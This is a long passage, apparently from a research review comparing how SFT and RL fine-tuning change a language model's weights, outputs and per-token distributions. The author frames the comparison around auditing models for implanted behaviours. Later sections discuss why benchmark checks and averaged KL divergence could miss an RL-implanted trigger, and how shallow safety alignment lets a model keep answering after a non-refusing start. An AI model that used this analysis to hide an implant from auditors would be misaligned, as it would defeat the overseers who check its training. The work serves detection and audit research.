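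Size alone could produce much of this contrast. A standard theorem, which the group itself uses, limits the sine of the rotation to the largest singular value of the change divided by the gap between neighbouring singular values of the original matrix. In the example above, a change of 0.2 and a gap of 5 between the two strongest channels allow a rotation of about 2 degrees at most, whatever the direction of the change. In the Qwen3-8B pipeline, Qi and colleagues report an SFT change of 29% of the norm of the original weights and an RL change of 0.2%. RL would hardly have rotated anything even if it did not favour particular directions. Comparing updates of equal norm would show whether it does.

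Zhu and colleagues ran a more direct test on individual entries. They rebuilt each matrix from only its strongest channels and marked the largest entries of the result as principal weights. RL changed fewer of these than chance would predict, and most of the ones it did change were small. But principal weights tend to be large, and bfloat16 hides changes to large weights most often, so rounding would produce the same result. Repeating the count in float32 would help show whether RL avoids principal weights or rounding hides the changes.

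The group then let RL change only selected weights in the 1.5-billion-weight model and averaged its scores on four maths tests:

| Weights that RL could change | Share of weights | Score after 320 steps | Score after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal half | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| The other half | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Small weights | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Small or non-principal weights | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
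| Random choice | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

The principal half did worst, and its outputs moved away from the base model most slowly. But the gap between the two halves is only about 1.5 points, and rounding would hold back training on large weights in any case. Similarly, in a separate experiment, PiSSA (a LoRA variant that starts from the principal directions) brought no clear gain over ordinary LoRA in RL and often collapsed at higher learning rates.

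### Rotating a layer without changing its function

Zhu and colleagues also altered the starting model, Qwen3-4B-Base, before running RL. In an attention layer, one matrix (V) produces values and another (O) turns them into the layer's output. Multiplying both by the same rotation completely changes their individual entries but not the layer's output, because the two rotations cancel. They rotated V and O in two layers, and in one of the two also reordered the attention heads, the parallel units that make up the layer. They then compared the positions of the weights that RL changed with those from a run on the unmodified model. The overlap fell to chance in the two altered layers and stayed high in all the others.

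This is good evidence that the positions depend on how the starting model stores its weights, not only on what the model computes or on the training data. It is weaker evidence that the principal directions do. Such a rotation leaves the singular values of both matrices unchanged, but it alters which entries are large or small, and therefore which weight changes survive rounding. Reordering heads would also lower the overlap at fixed positions if training made the same changes to each head in its new place.

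### Shared positions in unrelated runs

The overlap that Zhu and colleagues found between their five RL runs fits this picture. They measured it with the Jaccard index, the number of weights changed in both of two runs divided by the number changed in at least one. It was about 0.58, against 0.43 by chance. If two runs each change a share p of the weights, chance gives p/(2 − p), so 0.43 corresponds to runs that change about 60% of the weights. An index of 0.58 then means that about 73% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, moderately more than the 60% expected by chance. The runs were also less separate than the group's description, "disjoint data", suggests, because two used the same mixture of tasks, which included maths and code, the subjects of the other three.

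In one run, the weight changes fell in bands of rows and columns that were already visible after 240 steps and were in the same places after 1,200. Llama and Mistral models show similar bands after RL.

Runs on maths and on code change weights in similar positions, so the positions probably reveal little about what a model learned, though this is an inference and not a measured result. The direction of the change may be far more specific. Qi and colleagues compared pairs of RL runs that began with the same model and found that the cosine between their updates was only 0.003 to 0.037, where 1 means the updates point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated. Two runs can evidently change many of the same weights by different amounts, some up and some down. An auditor looking for an implant in a weight difference would do better to examine its main directions than a map of changed positions.

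### Size and angle across whole pipelines

Qi and colleagues wrote every update in the coordinates of the pretrained matrix. If U₀ and V₀ hold the output and input directions of its channels, the update becomes

$$P = U_0^{\top}\,\Delta W\,V_0$$

In the small example above, P equals the weight change. Its diagonal entries strengthen or weaken existing channels, and its off-diagonal entries connect the input of one channel to the output of another. If the matrix isn't square, part of the update may lie outside these directions.

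In every pipeline where RL or preference training followed SFT, the SFT change was larger. The later stage's change was 0.4% to 17% as large as the total. This could be because RL came second, when there was less left to learn, but several groups also ran RL directly on the pretrained model, and those changes were small too. The table gives each change as a share of the norm of the original weights, and each model's average on five maths tests:

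| Starting model (score) | Training | Size of change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (35.8) | SFT | 0.6% | 43.5 |
| | PPO, an RL algorithm | 0.1% | 50.1 |
| | RAFT, repeated SFT on the model's own best answers | 0.5% | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (35.8) | SFT, by another group | 2.4% | 35.0 |
| | PRIME | 0.1% | 42.1 |
| MiMo-7B (9.6) | SFT | 18.9% | 65.6 |
| | RL | 0.2% | 49.7 |

No two rows have equal performance. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the smaller RL changes came with higher scores, so their size doesn't indicate that the model learned less. On MiMo, the SFT model scored 16 points higher than the RL model, and its weight change was about 90 times as large. RAFT changed the weights nearly as much as SFT did, which suggests that training on the model's own answers doesn't guarantee a small update.

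The RL step after SFT was also nearly orthogonal to the SFT step. The cosines, calculated from the off-diagonal part of P, were all below 0.008. Random changes in such a large space are nearly orthogonal anyway, so Qi and colleagues compared each cosine with chance. Six of the twelve were significantly negative, three were weakly positive and three were no different from chance. Qi and colleagues interpreted the negative ones as a partial reversal of what SFT had done. Updates from SFT and RL run separately on the same pretrained model were more alike, with cosines of 0.009 to 0.146 excluding one outlying pair, but even 0.146 corresponds to an angle of 82 degrees.

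If an auditor's only earlier checkpoint is the pretrained model, the size of the weight change matters more than the angle. SFT will account for almost all of the weight difference, and any later RL stage will account for only a small part.

### The one matched pair

UniReason-14B is the outlier. Its SFT and RL versions had a cosine of 0.982 and updates of almost equal size. Qi and colleagues conclude that the choice of algorithm barely affects the direction of an update when the data and computation match.

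A more likely explanation is that Qi and colleagues subtracted the wrong starting checkpoint. They used Qwen3-14B, but Zhu and colleagues list Qwen3-14B-Base as the starting model and found that 68.3% of the RL version's weights are identical to it, which would be very hard to explain if training had started from another model. If training did start from Qwen3-14B-Base, both of Qi and colleagues' weight differences contain the same large gap between two Qwen releases, and they would look alike whatever the training had done.

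The published numbers fit this explanation closely. The supposed RL change is 8.25% of the original norm, while the RL runs in the table above moved the weights by 0.1% to 0.5%. The only other RL run from a pretrained model with a change of about 8% is an agent model for which the two groups also name different starting checkpoints. A shared gap of 8.25% plus an unrelated SFT change of 1.6% gives a total of 8.4% and a cosine of 0.98, matching the values Qi and colleagues report for the SFT version. The explanation is still an inference from the two groups' tables, and repeating the subtraction with Qwen3-14B-Base would settle it.

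UniReason is also the only pair in either study described as matched on the task, and the match covers only maths problems like those in training. On Qi and colleagues' five tests, the SFT version scored 49.1 and the RL version 66.5. Neither study therefore cleanly compares SFT and RL updates at equal performance.

### Does SFT distort the spectrum?

Zhu and colleagues say that SFT distorts the spectrum, while Qi and colleagues say that neither SFT nor RL changes it much. Both groups examined the Klear-Reasoner models built on Qwen3-8B-Base, so a difference in models can't explain the disagreement.

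Most of the disagreement between the two groups comes from the choice of measure. Qi and colleagues compared the lists of singular values by cosine similarity, which exceeded 0.9999 for every training stage. But cosine similarity mainly reflects the few largest singular values, and it stays at 1 if training multiplies every singular value by the same factor. Their stricter measure is the largest shift in any singular value, as a share of the largest singular value. For Klear-Reasoner this was 8.6% after SFT and 0.02% after RL. The two groups agree that SFT changes the spectrum more on this measure, but they differ over whether 8.6% is large.

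Qi and colleagues also tested whether these shifts affect performance by deleting the diagonal of P, which holds the changes in channel strength, and rerunning the maths tests. In 24 of the 25 cases where training had raised the score by at least a point, the score without the diagonal stayed within 4.3 points of the full model's. The exception, a 1.5-billion-weight model trained by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's answers, lost 20.3 points and got stuck in long loops of reconsidering its answers, with the word "Wait" appearing 172 times per answer instead of 46. So even where SFT changes the spectrum, that change usually isn't what improves the model.

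### Updates under LoRA

In full fine-tuning, SFT and RL runs usually differ in learning rate, data and length of training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) controlled more of these differences in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*. They trained eight Llama and Qwen models on maths problems with rank-16 LoRA, at four learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.005, using the same prompts, batch size and optimiser settings for both methods. They tracked the effective rank of the update, which ranges from 1, if the update lies in a single direction, to 16, if it is spread equally across all 16.

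The effective rank fell during GRPO training at every learning rate. During SFT it fell at the lowest and highest rates but rose at the intermediate ones, which were the best rates for the models that SFT improved. This agrees with the lower stable ranks of most RL updates in full fine-tuning.

To find the cause, Liu and colleagues turned SFT into GRPO one ingredient at a time:

1. SFT on reference answers.
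2. SFT on the model's own correct answers, collected once.
3. The same collected answers, right and wrong, each weighted by its score minus the average score for that prompt.
4. GRPO, with new answers sampled throughout.

The first two settings behaved alike, and so did the last two. The difference between the pairs came from subtracting the average, which makes training reduce the probability of wrong answers. The source of the answers and fresh sampling did not cause it.

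Shenfeld and colleagues found that on-policy sampling mattered and pushing down wrong answers did not, but they measured forgetting and output drift, whereas Liu and colleagues measured the shape of the update. The results seem to conflict, but both can hold if different components of RL control different effects on the model. In that case, knowing that a behaviour was implanted with RL is not enough to predict the traces it leaves.

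Liu and colleagues also report that RL rotates the LoRA update faster than SFT does at low learning rates. This need not contradict Zhu and colleagues' finding, because the two groups measured different rotations. Liu and colleagues tracked the directions of the LoRA update from an early step to later ones, whereas Zhu and colleagues tracked the principal directions of the whole matrix. An update can keep changing direction and still be too small to turn the matrix's principal directions. The LoRA runs had the same settings but different results, and SFT didn't improve every model.

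### Changes to internal features

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, studied what weight changes do inside a model for two unwanted behaviours, getting stuck in repetition and agreeing with whatever the user believes. For each behaviour, they picked out a small set of internal units whose activity predicts it, then found the few directions in which that activity mainly varies. Training can change a behaviour by moving these directions, which they call rewriting. It can also change a behaviour by what they call reweighting, which leaves the directions in place but changes how often the model enters the region the directions span, or how strongly that region affects the output. They conclude that SFT tends to rewrite, while training on rewards mainly reweights.

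If that holds for implants, RL would mostly increase the use of features already in the base checkpoint, and an auditor searching for new features might find few. But a weight change of 0.2% will probably leave internal directions closer to where they were than a change of 29%, whichever method produced it. The distinction between rewriting and reweighting would need to hold between updates of similar size to count as a property of the training method.

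How much fine-tuning appears to change a model also depends on what is compared. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, with SFT on four separate tasks and compared the activations before and after. The raw activations barely changed direction, with cosine similarities of at least 0.96 at all three layers he checked. He then passed them through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents them with a few active features from a large dictionary. The similarity between those features was as low as 0.557 in the late layer after training on a logical inference task, and about 0.71 after training on maths or on refusing harmful requests.

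Some of that fall may come from the autoencoder, which learned its dictionary from the original model and may describe a fine-tuned one less well. Features also switch on only above a threshold, so a slight shift in the activations can turn one on or off. Chopra ran no RL, so his result can't show that SFT changes a model more than RL does, but it does show that comparing raw activations can miss changes that comparing features detects. RL's apparently small effect would also need to be checked by comparing features.

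## Output drift and forgetting

Weights and activations matter mainly because they determine what a model outputs. According to the argument, RL changes those outputs less than SFT does. Most of the evidence comes from research on forgetting, the loss of performance on tasks that the latest training did not cover. If a model learns chemistry and then does worse at coding, its answers to coding questions must have changed.

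### Forgetting at equal gains

Any method forgets little if it trains gently enough, so we can learn almost nothing about which method forgets more by comparing one SFT run with one RL run. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models under different settings and compared how much each method forgot for the same gain on the new task.

The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also trained OpenVLA 7B, a model that controls a simulated robot arm, to pick up a can. Reinforcement learning gave a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else, with no penalty on KL divergence. Supervised fine-tuning used the same prompts. For maths and chemistry, its example answers came from stronger models (DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o), and the researchers kept only those with the correct final result. To measure forgetting,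 they tested the language models on six standard benchmarks of common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and coding, and tested the robot on opening and closing drawers.

The group plotted each trained model's new-task score against its old-task score. The best models form a frontier, where no other model does better on both tasks. The group kept the models within two points of this frontier and fitted a curve for each method.

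As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed with RL but fell with SFT. The contrast was sharpest in maths, where even a small gain through SFT came with a large loss of older ability. In chemistry and tool use, models trained with SFT kept some of their older skills until they reached a moderate score on the new task, then lost them quickly. Increasing model size didn't help much, as SFT on chemistry produced the same trade-off in Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights.

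The learning rates in the language experiments overlapped, at 0.00001 to 0.00009 for SFT and 0.00001 to 0.00005 for RL. Learning rate may explain much of the gap in the number of changed weights, but this overlap makes it a less likely explanation here.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern independently in four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion weights. They trained each model on one task and measured the average loss on the others, which included maths and two safety datasets. The SFT answers came from a 70-billion-weight Llama model. The two larger models gave these results, in percentage points:

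| Model | New task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| | Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
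| | Arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Llama's ordinary conversation got much worse after SFT on arithmetic puzzles, but not after RL on the same puzzles. Before training, judges preferred its chat answers to GPT-4's 41.6% of the time. The figure was 0.0% after SFT and 42.0% after RL.

The gap also appears when a model learns several tasks in a row. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on seven image-and-text tasks in sequence. By the end, the model trained with SFT had dropped an average of 10.4 points from its best score on each task, and the one trained with GRPO had dropped 2.3. This comparison is less clean, because SFT used ten times GRPO's learning rate and learned some tasks far better. On questions about medical images, SFT finished at 62.2%, against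 41.3% for GRPO and 21.8% for the untrained model. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports a similar gap for robot models that learn a sequence of tasks. They forget little with RL and much more with SFT instead.

### Predicting how much a model forgets

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting under any training method. Hundreds of complete RL runs on language models would take too much compute, so the researchers used a small image task. They first trained a three-layer network to classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it further on only the digits and measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

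In the digit task, any even label counted as correct for a picture of an even digit, and any odd label for a picture of an odd digit. A network could therefore reach 100% accuracy with many different output distributions, just as a language model can word a correct answer in many ways. RL rewarded any correct label. One version of SFT labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and another spread the labels for even digits over 0 and 4 and those for odd digits over 1 and 5. There were about 500 runs per method, with different learning rates, schedules and training lengths.

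When the group plotted forgetting against forward KL divergence on the new task (base checkpoint first), the SFT and RL runs fell on a single curve. The two SFT labellings had different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but they shared this curve too. The table gives the R² of each candidate, the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted quadratic curve accounts for:

| What changed | Measure | R² |
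|---|---|---|
| Outputs | forward KL divergence | 0.96 |
| | reverse KL divergence | 0.93 |
| | total variation (half the summed differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| | L2 distance | 0.56 |
| Weights | spectral norm (largest singular value of the change) | 0.58 |
| | squared change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| | sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |
| Activations | L2 distance | 0.55 |
| | L1 distance | 0.52 |

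Forgetting is a change in outputs, so output measures have a built-in advantage over weight measures. Weight measures also treat changes that strongly affect the outputs the same as changes that barely affect them. Fisher weighting is meant to correct for this, but it approximates the change in outputs only for small steps, and the weights may have moved too far in these runs for the approximation to hold.

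For the language models, forward KL divergence had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in estimating both KL and accuracy. The table covers only the image task, so nobody has shown by how much KL beats the weight measures in a language model. The group also compared internal representations in language models that had reached similar accuracy on the new task, using a score that equals 1 if two models place the same texts close together. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, the RL model scored 0.94 against the base model, and the SFT model scored 0.56.

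If KL divergence determines forgetting, SFT should do as well as RL when its labels require little drift. The image task is simple enough that one can calculate labels that are always correct and as close as possible to the starting network's outputs. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL, and SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL. Chen and colleagues found a similar result in language models. SFT on answers that a model had written during a GRPO run led to slightly less learning than GRPO and only slightly more forgetting.

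These results matter for the argument about implants because SFT's effect on a model's outputs depends heavily on the training answers, and suitable answers remove most of the difference between SFT and RL.

### Why training on a model's own answers limits drift

Shenfeld and colleagues explain RL's small drift with a lemma about rejection sampling (keeping only a model's accepted answers). Let p be the model's distribution over answers to one prompt, and let R(y) be 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. Of all distributions that give only accepted answers, rejection sampling produces the one closest to p in reverse KL divergence:

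$$q_{\text{RS}} = \arg\min_q \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[R(y)] = 1$$

Suppose a model gives four answers the probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the check accepts only the second and fourth.

| Answer | Starting probability | Accepted? | After rejection sampling | Labels that always name the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | no | 0 | 0 |
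| Second | 0.30 | yes | 0.857 | 0 |
| Third | 0.15 | no | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0.05 | yes | 0.143 | 1 |
| Reverse KL from the start | | | 1.05 nats | 3.00 nats |

The accepted answers have a total probability of 0.35, so rejection sampling multiplies the probability of each by 1/0.35. The divergence is therefore ln(1/0.35), or about 1.05 nats. Labels that always name the fourth answer are just as correct, but they give a divergence of ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0 nats.

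The proof splits the divergence into two parts. For any q that gives only accepted answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_{\text{RS}}) + \ln\frac{1}{p(\text{accepted})}$$

The last term is 1.05 nats here for any q. The other term is zero only if q keeps the accepted answers in their original proportions, and it adds 1.95 nats for the labels that always name the fourth answer.

RL with a reward of 1 or 0 repeats this reweighting. Each update moves the model towards the accepted part of its current output distribution. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that under certain conditions this process ends at the perfectly scoring policy closest to the starting model. One condition, which neural networks generally don't meet, is that the available policies form an exponential family, a mathematically convenient class of distributions. They present the theorem as an explanation of a tendency,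 not as a guarantee.

The theorem also concerns a different quantity from the one that predicts forgetting. It minimises reverse KL, while the best predictor was forward KL. The forward version is infinite if the trained model gives zero probability to anything the starting model sometimes said, so consider a model that still gives a little probability to the rejected answers:

| Probability left on rejected answers | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
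|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 nats | 2.35 nats |
| 0.1% | 1.04 nats | 3.84 nats |

As the model becomes more reliable, reverse KL barely changes but forward KL rises by more than half, so a small reverse KL doesn't imply a small forward KL. Among models that leave the same probability on rejected answers, both are smallest for the one that keeps the accepted answers in their original proportions. In the image task, they also predicted forgetting almost equally well.

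The lemma also fits some experiments poorly. SFT on the starting model's own accepted answers has exactly the distribution q<sub>RS</sub> as its target, so it should cause as little forgetting as RL. Chen and colleagues tested this by sampling five answers per prompt and keeping the correct ones. After training on general knowledge, the 1-billion-weight Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 for GRPO, and its KL divergence from the starting model was almost ten times as large as GRPO's. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT caused mild forgetting or none.

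A likely reason is that the lemma describes a whole distribution, while SFT had at most five samples from it for each prompt and trained on them twice. The model could learn those particular wordings instead of reweighting all its possible answers. Drawing new samples during training prevents this, because the training answers change as the model does. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the same kind of SFT changed few weights. Their model and settings were different, but the two results together suggest that an update could change few weights and still cause considerable forgetting.

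Theoretical comparisons of SFT and RL depend on the target of each objective. In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), the SFT objective fits only new data and, at its optimum, gives the old behaviour no weight. If a fraction of the training data comes from the old behaviour, the model retains the same fraction of it. The paper's RL objective has a target that already includes the old behaviour. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) notes that the result of this kind of comparison reflects the choice of target as well as the direction of the KL divergence.

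Chen and colleagues found a similar dependence in a simulation with bell curves. When a single curve moved from an old task to a new one, minimising forward KL (the analogue of SFT) caused slightly less forgetting than minimising reverse KL (the analogue of RL). When the model had a separate curve for each task, reverse KL left the old one almost intact, while forward KL did not. But reverse KL also caused forgetting if the new target was far from anything the model already did.

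### On-policy sampling or selective updates

Shenfeld and colleagues' four-way test suggested that RL forgets less because it samples on-policy, not because it pushes down wrong answers. Chen and colleagues support this conclusion with results from REINFORCE, an older RL algorithm that uses the raw reward. REINFORCE learned less than GRPO but generally forgot about as little. The main exception was Llama after instruction-following training, which lost 7.7 points with REINFORCE and 3.4 with GRPO. Removing the penalty on KL divergence also made little difference, except for the Llama models on the same task.

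Lai and colleagues offer a different explanation, that RL forgets less because it makes fewer unnecessary changes to the model. GRPO scores each answer against the others in its group, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the answers are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt causes no update. SFT pushes the model towards the reference answer every time, even on questions the model has already mastered or can't yet answer at all.

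The evidence against this explanation is only partial. REINFORCE and the "1–0 Reinforce" objective keep training on prompts that the model always gets right, yet they cause little forgetting, so skipping those prompts can't be essential. But neither objective updates the model on prompts where every answer fails. Both groups' tests therefore leave open whether skipping these failed prompts limits forgetting, because any method that learns only from a model's own successes will skip them.

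Lai and colleagues tested this explanation by removing prompts that the model never solved before RL began. Removing them gave older skills no extra protection, as forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. Their reward also gave a tenth of its weight to formatting, so wrong answers with different formatting would still earn unequal rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation would scale those small differences up to full-sized updates, and their runs may therefore not have skipped difficult prompts as often as the explanation requires. They describe the explanation as empirically motivated and say they did not directly measure how training on one task interferes with another.

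### Later tests of the KL prediction

Studies published after *RL's Razor* mostly agree that RL forgets less than SFT. They agree much less about KL divergence as a predictor.

*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) supports the prediction. Its experiments fine-tuned models on school maths under a wide range of settings, and scores for safety and helpfulness fell as KL divergence from the starting model rose. Larger models' scores fell less at the same divergence, so KL alone doesn't determine the size of the drop.

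Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between forward KL and forgetting across all their models, methods and tasks. Their results for two small models suggest why. GRPO always had the smallest KL and the least forgetting, which produces a correlation by itself. But between the two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger KL forgot less in four of six comparisons. KL was also not comparable across tasks. One Qwen model had a KL of 3.0 after training on general knowledge and lost 14.0 points on other tasks, while a Llama model had a KL of 70.6 after GRPO on arithmetic puzzles and lost none.

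Two other studies found the same inconsistency:

- *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation after training on one dataset and often a negative one after training on another. Each correlation rests on only six runs.
- *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that KL tracked forgetting when a model learned through evolution strategies (random changes to the weights, combined according to how well they score) but not when it learned through GRPO. The GRPO runs had a KL penalty and hardly forgot anything, so there was little for KL to predict.

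Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that earlier experiments made RL look better than it is. Some used datasets several years older than the model, which may have seen similar material in pretraining. They chose five recent image-and-text tasks, including navigation, geometry and financial charts, whose answers were less familiar to the model. A 4-billion-weight Qwen model learned them in sequence:

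| Method | Average score just after learning each task | Average score at the end | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | −22.5 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | −10.9 |
| GSPO, a later RL algorithm | 70.1 | 55.9 | −14.1 |

RL clearly forgot here, though only about half to two-thirds as much as SFT. Luo and colleagues object to measuring KL on the new task, because forgetting happens on old ones. They prove that the loss of average reward on an old task can't exceed

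$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\overline{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where B is the range of the reward, H the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and the last factor the average forward KL per token on the old task. With rewards from 0 to 1 and answers of up to 100 tokens, an average of 0.0002 nats per token guarantees a loss of at most 10 points. New-task KL gives no such guarantee unless the two tasks are similar. The bound is loose, however, and it runs in one direction only: a small KL rules out severe forgetting, but a large KL doesn't imply it.

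*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of large KL divergence with little forgetting. Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct was trained on science questions with SFT, then with RL. The RL model was further from the base model in KL divergence than the SFT model, but it kept more of its older abilities. It also overlapped more with the base model in the attention heads used for the task, at about 68% against 52% for the SFT model. The study covers one small model, and the RL model started with all the drift from SFT.

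KL divergence counts every change in wording, whether or not the change makes an answer worse. A model that starts to write "Answer: B" instead of "The answer is B" has drifted without forgetting anything. This may be why KL works best on the image task, where there is no wording to change.

None of these comparisons used models with more than 8 billion parameters, apart from Shenfeld and colleagues' SFT-only runs at 14 billion. Whether the gap between SFT and RL persists in the largest models is unknown.

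### What the weights can still reveal about forgetting

The total size of a weight change predicts forgetting poorly, but its location and direction are informative. Luo and colleagues recorded which weights moved most during each task and penalised further changes to them, which raised the average final score from 55.9 to 67.3. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights raised it only to 56.2.

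Bao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Calibration of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, edited models after SFT had finished. For each weight matrix they found the principal input directions, enough to account for half of the sum of its squared singular values, and undid SFT's change along them:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W_0 + \Delta W\,(I - P_0)$$

Here P₀ projects an input onto those directions, so the original matrix handles that part of the input and the fine-tuned matrix handles the rest. After SFT on maths, the edit raised the average score on six tests outside maths by 2.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.5 points for Qwen3-14B-Base. The maths scores also rose, by 2.9 and 2.4 points.

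This fits Zhu and colleagues' view that changes along the principal directions do the most damage, but those directions account for only part of the forgetting. SFT lowered the 14-billion-weight model's instruction-following score from 65.4 to 48.8, and the edit raised it only to 54.1. Averaging the weights from before and after SFT recovered almost as much as the edit did outside maths on the smaller model, 2.2 points, but recovered nothing on the larger one.

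### Auditing by benchmark regression

Standard benchmarks are a poor test for implants, even when an auditor has both checkpoints and can compare their scores. In Chen and colleagues' larger models, ordinary SFT with no implant lowered scores on other tasks by 5.6 to 38.5 points, so a drop is weak evidence that training did something undisclosed. After GRPO, the changes ranged from a gain of 0.5 points to a loss of 3.4. On a 1,000-question benchmark where both models get about half the answers right, chance alone can produce a difference of about 4 points. Unless the narrow training has broad side effects, an auditor who relies on benchmarks would probably see nothing unusual in a model that had acquired an implant through RL.

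A model can drift little on benchmarks and a lot on other prompts. The lemma sets a minimum drift for any training method, including RL, which can avoid only the drift beyond it. If the base checkpoint showed a behaviour with probability p, making the model always show it requires at least ln(1/p) nats of reverse KL on the prompts concerned. For a behaviour that the base checkpoint showed one time in a thousand, the minimum is 6.9 nats. That is a large shift on the prompts that trigger the behaviour, and benchmarks are unlikely to contain them. A behaviour that the base checkpoint already showed half the time needs only 0.69 nats, and less if the implant merely makes it more common.

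RL's good retention of old behaviours may also preserve an implant from an earlier training stage when an owner trains the model further. Lai and colleagues warn that methods which preserve a model's behaviour can preserve its biases and unsafe capabilities too. They did not test implants, but a round of RL on harmless tasks may not remove one.

KL divergence is more sensitive than benchmark accuracy because it also detects changes that leave answers correct. An auditor could compute it between the two checkpoints on a wide range of prompts and examine those with the largest values, since averaging over prompts would hide the effect of a rare trigger. Averaging over a whole answer can also hide drift confined to a few tokens.

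## Token depth: where in an answer the change sits

Training can change a few tokens of an answer a lot or all of them a little, and the average change per token doesn't distinguish the two. Suppose training moves a model's next-token distribution by 2 nats on each of the first 5 tokens of a 500-token answer and by 0.01 nats on each of the other 495. The average is 14.95 / 500, or about 0.03 nats per token. A second model that drifts by 0.03 nats on every token has the same average, although its opening has hardly changed. If the first model's answers were 2,000 tokens long, its average would also fall to 0.015 nats per token, even though its opening had changed just as much.

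Computing KL divergence separately at each position avoids this. Both models receive the prompt x and the same first k − 1 tokens of an answer y, and the investigator compares their distributions for the next token:

$$\mathrm{KL}_k = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{trained}}(\cdot\,|\,x, y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\,|\,x, y_{<k})\big)$$

The investigator then averages KL<sub>k</sub> over many prompts and plots it against k. If the trained model wrote the answers, the values add up to the KL divergence of the whole answer. Investigators often use other text, which changes what the plot measures.

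### Shallow safety alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) made this method widely known in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They call safety training shallow if it changes the base model's distribution mainly over the first few tokens of an answer. In a deeply aligned model, the effect continues further into the answer, so the model can still refuse after a bad start.

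The first case study examined how refusals begin. On a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, the chat version of Llama 2 7B began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the chat version of Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. The researchers then gave the pretrained models, which had no safety training, a refusal opening to continue. Depending on the opening, Llama's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, and Gemma's fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. A pretrained model can already continue a refusal, so safety training can succeed by changing little more than the opening.

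The per-token comparison suggests that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. For the same 330 requests, the researchers collected harmful answers from a version of GPT-3.5 whose safeguards had been removed. They then measured the KL divergence between the chat and pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma on this text, and found it much higher on the first few tokens than on later ones. A chat model would almost never write these answers itself, so the comparison measures how strongly it resists a harmful answer already under way, not how much its ordinary answers differ from the pretrained model's.

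When safety training is shallow, a model that starts an answer without refusing, whether by accident or by someone's design, tends to carry on answering. Further fine-tuning can also undo this training quickly, because it has to change only a few tokens.

### Why the change stops early

Shenfeld and colleagues' lemma on rejection sampling gives one reason to expect shallow changes. If a model keeps its accepted answers in their original proportions, Bayes' rule gives its new next-token probabilities:

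$$q_{\text{RS}}(y_k\,|\,y_{<k}) = p(y_k\,|\,y_{<k}) \times \frac{P(\text{accepted}\,|\,y_{\le k})}{P(\text{accepted}\,|\,y_{<k})}$$

A token's probability changes only if choosing it changes the chance that the finished answer will be accepted. Suppose a base model opens with a refusal one time in ten, always completes a refusal it has begun, and never refuses after any other opening. Accepting only refusals then raises the log-probability of a refusal's first token by ln 10, or 2.3 nats, and leaves the probabilities of its later tokens unchanged. In this idealised case, the smallest change that makes the model refuse is also completely shallow. The formula doesn't determine how the model should continue after a harmful opening, because no accepted answer contains one.

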